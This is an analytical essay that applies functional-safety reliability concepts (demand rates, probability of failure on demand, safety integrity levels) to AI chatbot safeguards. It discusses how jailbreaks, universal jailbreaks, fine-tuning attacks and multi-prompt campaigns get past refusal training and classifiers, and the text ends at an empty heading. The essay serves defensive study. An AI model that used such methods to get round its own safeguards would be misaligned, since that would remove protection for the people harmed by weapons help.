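# Harmful requests as demands on a safety function: can AI safeguards be given a probability of failure on demand?

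## What do "demand" and "probability of failure on demand" mean in functional safety?

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. The *IEC61508 Guide* gives the example of a sensor in an electric motor's windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats. Insulation that tolerates the heat may guard against the same hazard, but it does not count as functional safety.

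The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, in 1998. The current edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Other standards adapt it to particular industries, such as IEC 61511 for process industries like oil, gas and chemicals. Engineers who work to these standards ask how often something calls on a protective system and how likely the system is to fail when called on. One can ask the same about a chatbot by treating each harmful request as a call on its safeguards, but the terms come from work with valves and sensors, so they are easiest to explain with a physical example.

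### A drum, a valve and a demand

The example is a flare system analysed in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025), from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and the research organisation SINTEF. When part of a process plant has to shed pressure, its gas flows into a vessel called the flare knockout drum. The drum's outlet stays shut until the pressure inside reaches a set level, when it should open so that the gas can pass to the flare and burn. The hazardous event is that the outlet fails to open.

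IEC 61508 starts from the equipment under control and the control system that runs it. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) describes the equipment under control as the equipment that provides some benefit or utility, which here means the drum and the process that feeds it. Engineers identify the hazards that the equipment and its controls pose, and compare each risk with what they are prepared to tolerate. If a risk is too high, they can redesign the equipment or add a protective system with one or more safety functions. A safety function is an action that the protective system must carry out to reach or keep a safe state when a specified hazardous condition arises. Its specification covers what the function must do and how reliably.

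In the flare system, the safety function is to open the outlet when the pressure gets too high. Three devices carry it out in sequence. A pressure transmitter measures the pressure, a logic solver (in effect a small computer) compares the reading with the trip point, and an emergency valve opens. If any of them fails, the function fails. A second layer of protection, a mechanical element with no electronics, opens by itself at a slightly higher pressure.

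A demand is an event or condition that requires the safety function to act. In the flare system, a demand occurs each time the pressure reaches the trip point, and Lundteigen and colleagues assume a demand rate of two to five times a year. A demand occurs whether or not the transmitter registers it, so the number of times the valve has opened is a reliable count of demands only if the function has never failed and never acted without cause. Engineers call an action without cause a spurious trip and track these separately, because an unneeded shutdown interrupts production and can create dangers of its own. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* gives the example of a railway signalling system, where a spurious trip leaves staff to direct trains by hand, with more room for human error.

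The emergency valve does nothing between demands, so it could seize in January without anyone knowing until the pressure rose in June. Plants therefore run proof tests, which are periodic checks for faults that would otherwise stay hidden until a demand. Carrone's list of what a proof test covers includes every input device, the trip points, the logic, the response time and each path through any duplicated equipment. The household equivalent is pressing the button on a smoke alarm, which Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) recommends doing once a month.

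### Probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability that the safety function fails to act when a demand occurs. It is an average because the probability changes with time, and is lowest just after a proof test and highest just before the next. Lundteigen and Rausand define PFD as the mean of this probability over one test interval.

For a single device the average is easy to work out. Suppose that hidden dangerous faults arise at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that a proof test has just shown the device to be sound. The chance that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. So the chance of finding the device dead climbs in a nearly straight line, from zero just after the test to λτ just before the next test, τ hours later. The average height of that line is half its final height:

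PFD ≈ λ × τ ÷ 2, or failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

Calculating the downtime gives the same result. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, show that PFD equals the average share of the interval during which the function is down. A fault is as likely to arise early in the interval as late, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Multiplying that time by the expected number of faults, λτ, and dividing by the length of the interval gives λτ ÷ 2.

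When several independent devices must all work, their small probabilities of failure add up. For the flare function, Lundteigen and colleagues assume 1 hidden dangerous fault per million hours for the transmitter, 0.1 for the logic solver and 3 for the valve, a total of 4.1. They call these figures hypothetical but close to handbook values. With a proof test every 2,439 hours, or roughly every hundred days, the formula gives a PFD of 0.005, so the function would fail on one demand in 200.

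The derivation assumes that faults arise at random as hardware ages, that the test finds every one of them, and that repair takes little time. Engineers call design mistakes, such as specifying the wrong trip pressure or leaving an error in the logic solver's program, systematic faults. These faults are present immediately after a test as well as before it, and testing more often does not make them less likely to cause a failure. According to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard instead sets requirements for avoiding and controlling them, and lets a manufacturer claim the numerical target once the function meets every requirement. Carrone points out that software does not wear out, so all of its faults are systematic. The formula therefore applies only to a single channel of hardware with hidden random faults.

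### From PFD to a hazard rate

PFD on its own does not show how often something bad will happen. For that one needs the demand rate as well. If demands arrive d times a year, and the function is down for a fraction PFD of the time, then on average d × PFD demands a year will arrive while it is down. The hazard rate is the frequency of hazardous events that get past the safety function:

hazard rate = demand rate × PFD

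With two demands a year and a PFD of 0.005, the flare function lets through 0.01 events a year, or one in a century.

The IEC text reproduced in the automation company Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* restricts this multiplication to cases where the protective system is adequately independent of whatever causes the demands. Suppose that one pressure transmitter served both the ordinary control system and the emergency function. If it stuck at a low reading, the control system would let the pressure climb, which creates a demand, and the emergency function would not detect the rise. Because the same fault would cause the demand and disable the function, the true hazard rate would be far above d × PFD.

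In the flare system an event that gets past the first function becomes a demand on the mechanical element. The white paper's figures imply that this element fails one time in a hundred, and its authors set the tolerable frequency of the final hazardous event at one in 10,000 years. The requirement on the first function is then

d × PFD × 0.01 ≤ 0.0001 per year

or, more simply, PFD ≤ 0.01 ÷ d. The more often the pressure rises, the more reliable the valve and its electronics have to be.

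### Modes of operation and safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into three modes. In low-demand and high-demand modes, the function acts only on demand. Demands come no more than once a year in low-demand mode and more often than that in high-demand mode. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation. Intertek gives a home smoke alarm as an example of low demand. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* lists furnace burner control and fly-by-wire control of an aircraft's flight surfaces as continuous functions. When one of these functions fails dangerously, the hazard follows without any further event unless another protection prevents it.

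For low-demand functions, the standard states the required reliability as a PFD. For the other two modes it uses PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures of the safety function per hour. It does so because, when demands are frequent or continuous, nearly every dangerous failure will meet a demand before testing can find it, so the important quantity is how often the function fails. Each measure has four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. The last column below, which is not in the standard's own table, converts PFH into failures per year, taking a year as 10,000 hours, as Carrone does (the exact figure is 8,760).

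| SIL | PFD (low-demand mode) | PFH (high-demand and continuous mode) | PFH over a year of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | 0.00001 to 0.0001 per year |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour | 0.0001 to 0.001 per year |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour | 0.001 to 0.01 per year |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour | 0.01 to 0.1 per year |

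Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. The second and fourth columns contain the same numbers, and at one demand a year they also mean the same thing, because the hazard rate is then 1 × PFD per year. At other demand rates the meanings differ, so what a SIL tells the reader depends on which column it came from. For example, a function with a PFD of 0.005 is in the middle of the SIL 2 band. At a hundred demands a year it would let through a hazardous event every two years, whereas a SIL 2 function by the PFH column may fail at most about once in a century.

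The 2010 edition also allows no target for a single protective system below a PFD of 0.00001 or a PFH of 10⁻⁹ per hour. It presents these values as the lowest that relatively complex systems could achieve at the time.

### What a rising demand rate does to the requirement

With two to five demands a year, the flare function is in high-demand mode. For this mode, IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, permits either PFD or PFH but gives no guidance on which to use. Lundteigen and colleagues set out to examine this gap. They first used PFD, and extended the demand rate to 20 a year only for illustration.

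| Demands per year | Required PFD | SIL | Longest test interval | Proof tests per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 2 | 2,439 hours | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 2 | 976 hours | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2 | 488 hours | 18.0 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 3 | 244 hours | 35.9 |

The valve, the drum and the tolerable risk are the same in every row, so the demand rate alone moves the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. To meet the stricter requirement, the plant must test the same hardware every ten days instead of every hundred, which keeps the number of tests per demand at 1.8. If the tolerable frequency were ten times lower, the plant would need 18 tests per demand, or nearly one a day at 20 demands a year. Lundteigen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, partly because so much testing would wear out the equipment. They recommend that industry develop a way to count successful responses to real demands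 as tests, alongside the scheduled ones.

With the same inputs, the PFH route gives a different result. Dividing the tolerable frequency by the mechanical element's 0.01 allows 0.01 dangerous failures of the first function a year, or about 1.1 per million hours. This is a SIL 1 target, and it is the same at any demand rate. The hardware misses it because the three devices together fail 4.1 times per million hours, and the PFH formula for a single chain gives no credit for proof tests. On the PFD route, the same devices pass at two demands a year if the plant tests them every hundred days. PFH is more pessimistic here because it counts every dangerous failure as if a demand were certain to expose it, although with two demands and 3.6 tests a year, the tests would find most of these failures first.

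### Why one demand a year?

The line between low and high demand looks arbitrary, and Lundteigen and Rausand put it to their students as an open question. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 counted a function as low-demand only if demands came no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as proof tests. The 2010 edition dropped the comparison with proof tests and kept the once-a-year limit. IEC's *mode of operation (SIL)* (2025), an entry in the commission's data dictionary, still uses the old wording.

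The arithmetic behind the discarded criterion is sound. Substituting the formula for PFD into the formula for the hazard rate gives d × λτ ÷ 2. When d is greater than 2 ÷ τ, or twice the proof-test frequency, this exceeds λ, so the formula predicts more hazardous events than failures. That cannot be right if someone repairs the function after each failure that a demand exposes. Above that demand rate, the demands reveal failures as the tests otherwise would, and the failure rate is a better estimate of the hazard rate.

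Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has long sat on an American committee for these standards, makes a similar argument in the firm's podcast. He calls the one-year line technically incorrect and says it stands in for the assumption that plants test about once a year. If a plant tests a function every ten years and sees a demand every year, it will probably discover a failure when the function doesn't respond to a demand, not during a test, even though one demand a year counts as low. Marszal would classify functions by comparing how often demands occur with how often the function is tested. The arithmetic supports that view, though an engineer can apply the one-year line before anyone has set a test schedule.

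A third edition of the standard is close but not yet out. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists that part as in development. In *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), Gofore expected the main parts to become official in 2027. The three modes will probably stay, since the draft definitions in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) give each a separate entry. The new first part clarifies how artificial intelligence, as a class of software technology, falls within the standard's scope. It also leaves malevolent action largely to other standards, since the series sets no requirements of its own for it outside the analysis of hazards and risks.

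### The safeguards of a chatbot

The protection around an AI chatbot also comes in layers. A safeguard is any measure that stops the model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. The first layer is usually the model itself, which its developer trains to refuse requests for such help. Many developers add classifiers, separate programs that score text for signs of harm. An input classifier screens the user's prompt, and an output classifier checks the model's response and can block it or cut it off partway. In a slower layer, the company looks for patterns of misuse in accounts and bans the people responsible. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help these safeguards are meant to block. An input that overcomes the model's training may still fail because the output classifier blocks the response, much as gas may still escape through the mechanical element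 when the emergency valve is stuck.

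## How does the scheme carry over to a chatbot, term by term?

In the flare system, it is clear what needs protection, what provides it and when it has to act. A chatbot has a counterpart for each, but some fit badly. Nobody appears to have published a full mapping of demands and PFD onto harmful requests, so the table below derives one from the definitions in IEC 61508. It treats each exchange (one user prompt and the model's response) separately.

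| Term | Flare system | Chatbot | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment under control | The drum and the process that feeds it | The AI model and the service around it | Strained | The model contains one of its own safeguards |
| Hazard | Pressure in a closed drum | The model's ability to give harmful help | Strained | Harm follows only if a person acts on the help |
| Demand | The pressure reaches the trip point | A harmful request arrives | Strained | Text has no trip point, and the sender wants the function to fail |
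| Safety function | Open the outlet | Withhold the harmful help | Strained | Nobody can specify exactly what counts as harmful |
| Safe state | The outlet is open and gas flows to the flare | The user has received no harmful help | Close | A refusal or a blocked response achieves it at once |
| Dangerous failure | The outlet stays shut at high pressure | Harmful help reaches the user | Strained | It can happen with every part in working order |
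| Spurious trip | The outlet opens without cause | The chatbot refuses a harmless user | Close | The action is unneeded and has costs of its own |
| Proof test for outages | Check that the transmitter, logic solver and valve respond | Check that the safeguard is running and can block a response | Close | The test finds a hidden outage, and repair ends it |
| Proof test for defeats | No counterpart | Send the safeguard known jailbreaks | No fit | A pass does not show that the safeguard is sound |

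The safe state is the easiest term to carry over, because a chatbot can always send nothing, whereas an aircraft's flight controls cannot simply stop. Spurious trips, which for a chatbot are refusals of safe content, also carry over well, and testers already count them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranks safety classifiers by a score that balances the unsafe content they catch against the safe content they wrongly refuse.

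The demand and the safety function are harder to carry over. A trip point is a number on a gauge, so two engineers with the same reading will agree on whether a demand has occurred. Two people who read the same chemistry question may disagree about whether it is a demand, because that depends on what the sender means to do. The difficulty is common to most uses of AI in safety. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, reports that AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, which makes hazard analysis very difficult.

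The hazard row depends on what counts as harm. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report on the use of AI in and around safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. Both take their definitions from IEC 61508, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. A page of instructions is not itself harm in this sense, but a harmful response fits the definition of a hazardous event, one that "may result in harm", even if the user never acts on it.

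*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety, which protects a system's surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile actors in its surroundings. A jailbreak is a problem for both fields, since someone attacks the model to get help in harming other people.

### Refusal training and separate classifiers

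The equipment row fits a chatbot poorly because a chatbot's first safeguard is part of the equipment. Developers train a model to refuse by adjusting the same network that produces its answers. In the flare system, this would be like changing the drum's metal to resist high pressure instead of adding a valve.

IEC 61508 covers such changes, but not as functional safety. TR 5469 gives the standard's order of preference for reducing risk: making the design inherently safe, then adding guards and protective devices, then informing users. Functional safety belongs to the second step. Refusal training looks more like inherently safe design, and a separate classifier looks like a protective device. An account ban usually comes after the request that provoked it, so it reduces the number of later demands but does not lower the PFD on the first one.

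A safeguard inside the model is harder to test than a separate one. In ordinary safety engineering, as TR 5469 describes it, each risk has its own countermeasures, which engineers design not to interfere with one another so that they can check each separately. But training examples added to reduce one risk may alter the model's behaviour on another, and nobody can test their influence in isolation. A developer who retrains a model to refuse more questions about explosives therefore also has to retest its refusals on poisons. Developers can test a separate classifier alone and replace it without changing the model.

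The PFD also depends on where one draws the boundary between the equipment and the safety function. Suppose that 1,000 harmful requests arrive, the model wrongly complies with 4% of them, and an output classifier misses 2% of the resulting responses. On average, 0.8 harmful responses reach users. If the model's refusals count as part of the safety function, all 1,000 requests are demands and the PFD is 0.0008, which is in the SIL 3 band. If they count as part of the equipment, only the 40 harmful responses are demands, and the PFD is the classifier's miss rate of 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 band. Users get the same protection either way, so a PFD for a chatbot means little unless the developer also states what the safety function includes and what counts as a demand on it.

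### Are the layers independent?

Multiplying 4% by 2% assumes that the classifier does no worse on the requests that get past the model than on others. The process industry makes the same assumption in layers of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each layer. According to *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), this method requires the layers to be independent of each other and of the initiating event.

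A chatbot's layers may not be independent of each other or of the initiating event. The developer may train the model and the classifier on similar examples of harm, which would make them fail on similar requests. TR 5469 notes that inputs crafted to fool one AI model generally work on models with other architectures too. The person who creates the demand can also word it to defeat the safeguards. This resembles the shared pressure transmitter, where one fault both raises the pressure and disables the valve, except that the person acts deliberately.

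Even a little dependence can matter a great deal. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which applies lessons from the underground experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, treats two barriers that share a common cause of failure. If q_cc is the probability that the common cause defeats both, and q₁ and q₂ are the barriers' failure probabilities when it does not, then

probability that both fail = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

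With q₁ at 4%, q₂ at 2% and no common cause, 0.8 requests in 1,000 get through, as before. If one request in 100 is of a kind that gets past both layers, 10.8 in 1,000 get through, more than thirteen times as many. A test of the classifier alone would give little warning of this, because it would show a miss rate of about 3% across all harmful requests, while the classifier misses about 22% of those that get past the model.

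The probability that both layers fail always equals the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails given that the first has. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this rule to combine three layers of protection for AI agents without assuming that the layers are independent. For a chatbot, applying the rule means measuring the second probability by testing the classifier on requests that have already got past the model's refusals.

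### Switched off or defeated

The dangerous-failure row covers two different things. A safeguard may not be running when the request arrives, because someone has switched it off or the request came by a route that bypasses it. Or it may be running normally and the input defeats it. Let U be the chance that a demand finds the safeguard not running, and q the chance that a demand beats it when it is. For a single safeguard with nothing behind it,

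PFD = U + (1 − U) × q

The first term covers demands that meet no safeguard, so all of them succeed. The second covers the rest, of which a share q succeed.

TR 5469 similarly distinguishes malicious inputs that break the execution of software from those that make an AI model compute the wrong output without any malfunction. Existing security standards deal with the first kind. TR 5469 warns that following standards and best practice for non-AI systems is not enough for the second.

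The hardware formulas apply to U. A classifier that has stopped working without anyone noticing is much like a seized valve. In one such outage, a classifier was off for eleven months on one channel. If outages begin at a steady rate λ and the developer checks for them at intervals of τ, U is about λτ ÷ 2, as for the valve. The formula is less reliable if outages cluster around software updates, or if attackers look for the channel where the safeguard is off.

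Jailbreak tests estimate q, and proof tests do nothing to reduce it. To see the difference, suppose that a classifier stops silently once every two years on average:

| Interval between checks | U | PFD if q = 0.05 | PFD if q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.021 | 0.070 | 0.021 |
| One day | 0.0007 | 0.051 | 0.0008 |

Checking daily instead of monthly cuts U to a thirtieth. That nearly solves the problem for a classifier that very rarely misses a demand, but it hardly helps one that misses one demand in twenty, because the PFD can never fall below q. The simple formula for the valve has no such minimum.

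This is also why the proof test needs two rows in the table. The usual calculation assumes that equipment is "as good as new" after each periodic test. *Probability of failure of the safety function* (Iddir, 2024) traces this assumption to part 6 of IEC 61508. Restarting a stopped classifier does restore it, but a test in which it blocks a hundred known jailbreaks shows only that it blocks those hundred.

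A developer can reduce U further by having the service hold every response until the classifier has passed it. An outage then stops the chatbot instead of leaving it unprotected, so dangerous failures become spurious trips, which users will report within minutes. Refusal training needs no such arrangement, because it is present whenever the model runs, but someone may still remove it, for instance where a developer lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) cites research at Stanford in which fine-tuning attacks bypassed the safeguards of two older models, in 72% of cases for Claude Haiku and 57% for GPT-4o. Such removals belong in U, but they are deliberate, so a constant failure rate does not describe them.

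### Can a fixed fault have a probability?

IEC 61508 assigns no failure probability to design faults in software, and a jailbreak exploits something close to a design fault. Other standards take the same position. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, quotes the US military's system safety standard, which calls the probability of failure of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and a similar passage from the main standard for aircraft software. Khlaaf applies the point to AI and argues that measuring software through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help to uncover the design problems behind them. The reply is that a fixed fault still gives each demand a probability of failure if demands arrive at random. If a program always gives the wrong answer on the same 0.1% of inputs, and users draw inputs evenly from the whole range, each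 demand has a 0.001 chance of failure, even though only the choice of input is random. On this view, q is the probability that a demand hits a fault, not the probability that the safeguard has one, which is practically 1 if Help Net Security's headline is right.

Chatbots add a second source of chance, because they usually choose their words partly at random and so may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) repeats the same prompts many times and finds that the probability of failure varies substantially with the prompt and with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is.

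The reply holds, but it means that q depends on both the safeguard and its demand profile, the probability distribution of the demands it meets in use, whereas a valve's failure rate depends mostly on the valve. The same classifier has one q against curious teenagers and another against a patient expert. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes an attempt to make this dependence explicit. It assigns probabilities to failures within stated models of how a conversation might go, instead of giving a single score on a list of prompts. Khlaaf's objection is still worth taking seriously as practical advice, because a low q doesn't identify the remaining faults or show how to fix them.

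### What the scheme adds

The strongest argument for using the scheme anyway is that it requires a developer to set a target. The developer has to say which harm the safeguard is meant to prevent, how often people will ask for help causing it, and how many successful requests are tolerable.

Suppose a developer expects 10,000 requests a year for help with one kind of weapon and will tolerate one success in ten years. The required PFD is 0.1 ÷ 10,000, or 0.00001, the lowest target that IEC 61508 allows for a single protective system. If the developer cannot achieve this, it can add another layer, reduce the number of demands or admit to tolerating more successes. A jailbreak success rate alone would not show the developer that it faces this choice, because the rate has no target to be compared with.

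Security analysts already multiply a demand rate by a probability of failure. In FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for quantifying the risk from attacks, the number of losses per year is the threat event frequency times the vulnerability. A threat event is an attempt by an attacker, and vulnerability is the probability that an attempt causes a loss, so the two correspond to demand rate and PFD. FAIR is a useful precedent because its demands come from people trying to get past the defence. Analysts estimate vulnerability by comparing the attackers' capability with the strength of the defence, so they have to revise the estimate when the attackers improve. The dependence on a demand profile is therefore already part of the method.

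The nearest published calculation for chatbots comes from Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% rely mainly or only on the share of tests passed or failed, and they propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a harmful category. Multiplying prevalence by the number of queries a year and by 1 − refusal rate, which takes the place of the probability of failure on demand, gives a hazard rate. Yu and colleagues cite safety integrity levels as an example of how engineers set target probabilities, but they do not describe requests as demands.

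The paper illustrates the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, taking refusal rates from a benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, but sexual content was over a hundred times as common, at 5.93% of queries against 0.05%. The formula therefore gives about 1 harmful response per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. The published table lists about 120 for sexual content and 1,150 for violence and extremism, but its own inputs give about 900 and 150. The corrected figures still support the general point that categories with similar refusal rates can produce very different numbers of harmful responses.

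The calculation also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses those in the benchmark. Yu and colleagues are cautious about this assumption and recommend calling such results observed frequencies rather than probabilities.

Other researchers have borrowed different parts of reliability engineering. Lohn compared the error rates of image classifiers with the SIL bands, treating each image as one use. The best systems of 2020 failed more than once in a hundred uses, which put them at the lowest level or below it. The comparison used images like those the systems had trained on and involved no attackers. Topol's *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (2026) models the time until a jailbreak succeeds, much as an engineer might model the time until a component fails. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) instead borrows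 the nuclear industry's strategies that need no probabilities, such as building in extra strength and dividing a system into compartments so that damage cannot spread.

### Existing guidance on AI and safety functions

The University of York white paper *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods* (2024) examines the common idea that "guardrails" control the risks of AI. York's researchers ask whether this view is too simple, and draw on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, especially in general-purpose AI. The mapping gives some support to their doubt, because "guardrail" can refer to refusal training, a classifier or an account ban, and these act on different terms of the hazard rate.

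TR 5469 is more detailed but is meant for industrial systems. It sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function. At Level A1, AI can make automated decisions inside the safety-related system. At Level D, AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional safety standards, Class II can meet them only with additional methods, and Class III has no known adequate methods.

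An output classifier that blocks responses by itself would be at Level A1. It is usually a deep neural network, and under TR 5469 deep learning models are expected to fall in Class II or III. If the classifier is in Class III, the guidance offers no way to show that it reduces risk enough. If it is in Class II, developers can combine checks on how they built it with statistical tests. TR 5469 accepts failure-rate targets for functions that cannot be proved correct, and sets the size of the test set from the target and the required confidence. This approach is closer to the reply about fixed faults than to IEC 61508, which does not quantify them.

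Industrial designers can often avoid the problem by choosing Level D. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), AI helps operators see where leaking hydrogen is spreading, while a separate emergency shutdown system with a conventional logic solver carries out the safety function. Chatbot developers cannot do this, because a conventional program cannot reliably recognise a harmful request. As Help Net Security explains, the richness of language makes it ambiguous whether a text complies with any finite set of rules. The protective system for an AI model therefore has to be another AI model, and in TR 5469 the independence of such a monitor is part of the argument for using it.

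TR 5469 also leaves out the main problem, controlling the malevolent action itself, though it covers keeping a system functionally safe in the presence of AI-specific security threats. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will go somewhat further. BSI, the British standards body, reports that the series includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, and that experts on AI and on functional safety are writing it together. The first part will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from DIN, the German standards body. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

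None of this is likely to let a developer claim a SIL for a chatbot's safeguards soon. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for system safety specialists, calls TR 5469 a first attempt and its successor much more detailed. He adds that nobody he knows who is working on the third edition of IEC 61508 sees any way for a deep neural network to meet the standard's software requirements. A classifier could achieve a PFD of 0.005 in tests and still not be a SIL 2 function, because a SIL also depends on how engineers specified, built and checked the system.

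## What counts as one demand: a prompt, a conversation or a whole campaign?

The trip point makes demands on the flare system easy to count. The nearest thing a chatbot has to one is the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request, and developers move it for reasons unrelated to how many people want harmful help. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. The company later rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from and retrained it, and in Anthropic's tests the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. If a demand were anything that triggers the classifier, the demand rate would have dropped sharply with the update, even though users were asking for the same things.

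Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use (helpful for good or harmful ends), very likely harmless but blocked as a precaution, and clearly harmless. The update mainly let through more of the harmless requests. The threshold for blocking depends partly on how many harmless users Anthropic is willing to inconvenience, so a request that triggers the safeguard isn't necessarily a demand, meaning an event that requires the safeguard to act.

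Without a trip point, anyone counting demands has to decide which requests are demands, and where one demand ends and the next begins.

### One actor, sixty prompts

Suppose someone who wants to make a weapon sends a chatbot 60 prompts over six weeks, in 12 conversations from two accounts. The chatbot refuses 57 of the prompts and answers 3. The three answers come in two conversations from the same account.

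| Unit | Demands | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Conversation | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Account | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Campaign | 1 | 1 if three answers are enough, otherwise 0 | 100% or 0% |

Depending on the unit, the same six weeks give a failure share anywhere from 0% to 100%. The hazard-rate formula works with any of these units, provided that the demand rate and the PFD use the same one. Sixty prompts times 5% gives three harmful answers, and 12 conversations times 17% gives two conversations with harmful answers. Mixing units makes the result meaningless. For example, an analyst who expects one such campaign a year, and takes the 5% from a test that scored single prompts, would predict one successful campaign in twenty years, because the calculation multiplies a number of campaigns by a failure rate for prompts.

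Prompts are the easiest unit to count, but the count depends partly on the actor's persistence. If an actor sends 60 harmful prompts and gets three answers, the failure rate is 5%. If the actor then rewords the refused questions another 40 times without success, the rate drops to 3%, but the actor still has the same three answers. Conversations have a similar weakness, since in most chat products the user decides when to start a new one.

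### How much help does the harm require?

To track harm, one demand should cover the smallest amount of help that can cause it. For some harms, this is a single answer. One reply about methods of self-harm may be enough to endanger a person in crisis, so each prompt counts as a demand.

Biological weapons are different if Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is right. It assumes that making one takes months and that a non-expert would need persistent guidance, with dozens of queries over weeks or even months. On this assumption, the right unit is the campaign. An actor who got answers to three of 60 queries would probably still be far from having a weapon, so the safeguards would have succeeded on the one demand they faced.

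The assumption also determines which jailbreaks Anthropic worries about most. These are universal jailbreaks that leave the quality of the model's answers largely intact, because an actor who needs dozens of good answers gets little from a trick that works once. To see why this matters, compare two situations in which the chatbot answers 5% of harmful prompts. In the first, every prompt has an independent 5% chance of success. In the second, one actor in twenty has a universal jailbreak and gets every answer, and the other nineteen get none. If each actor sends 60 prompts, the chance that a campaign gets the answers it needs is as follows:

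| Answers needed | Independent prompts | One actor in twenty has a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 58% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 5% |

The first figure comes from the formula for at least one success in n independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 0.05 and n = 60. The others come from the same binomial model. Independent failures are much worse than a universal jailbreak when the harm needs a single answer, but the universal jailbreak is about seventy times worse when the harm needs ten. The success rate per prompt is the same in both situations, so converting it into a PFD per campaign also requires knowing how many answers the goal needs and how much the successes cluster.

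In its February report, Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out with no further help. It writes that it is "not in a position to have a confident view" on this, though it expects actors with months to spend to gain far more from continuing help. Anthropic argues that its classifiers would still reduce the risk if short interactions were enough, because they are meant to block brief guidance too, but it is less confident of the result in that case.

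In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the August edition, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that sustained help probably adds more risk than a single interaction. But he objects that an actor may be stuck on only one or a few steps, and that one interaction could supply what is missing. In the 60-prompt example, if the three questions the chatbot answered concerned those steps, the 57 refusals would do little to stop the actor.

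*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a user who had the Opus 5 model draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The draft covered the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans, and took one session of about an hour. The user was a working scientist and the product was a proposal, so the case does not test the assumption about non-experts and weapons. But it does make a fixed minimum of dozens of queries harder to rely on as models improve. Until there is better evidence, the cautious rule is to count a campaign as a safeguard failure once it gets any substantive answer.

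### Campaigns, accounts and bans

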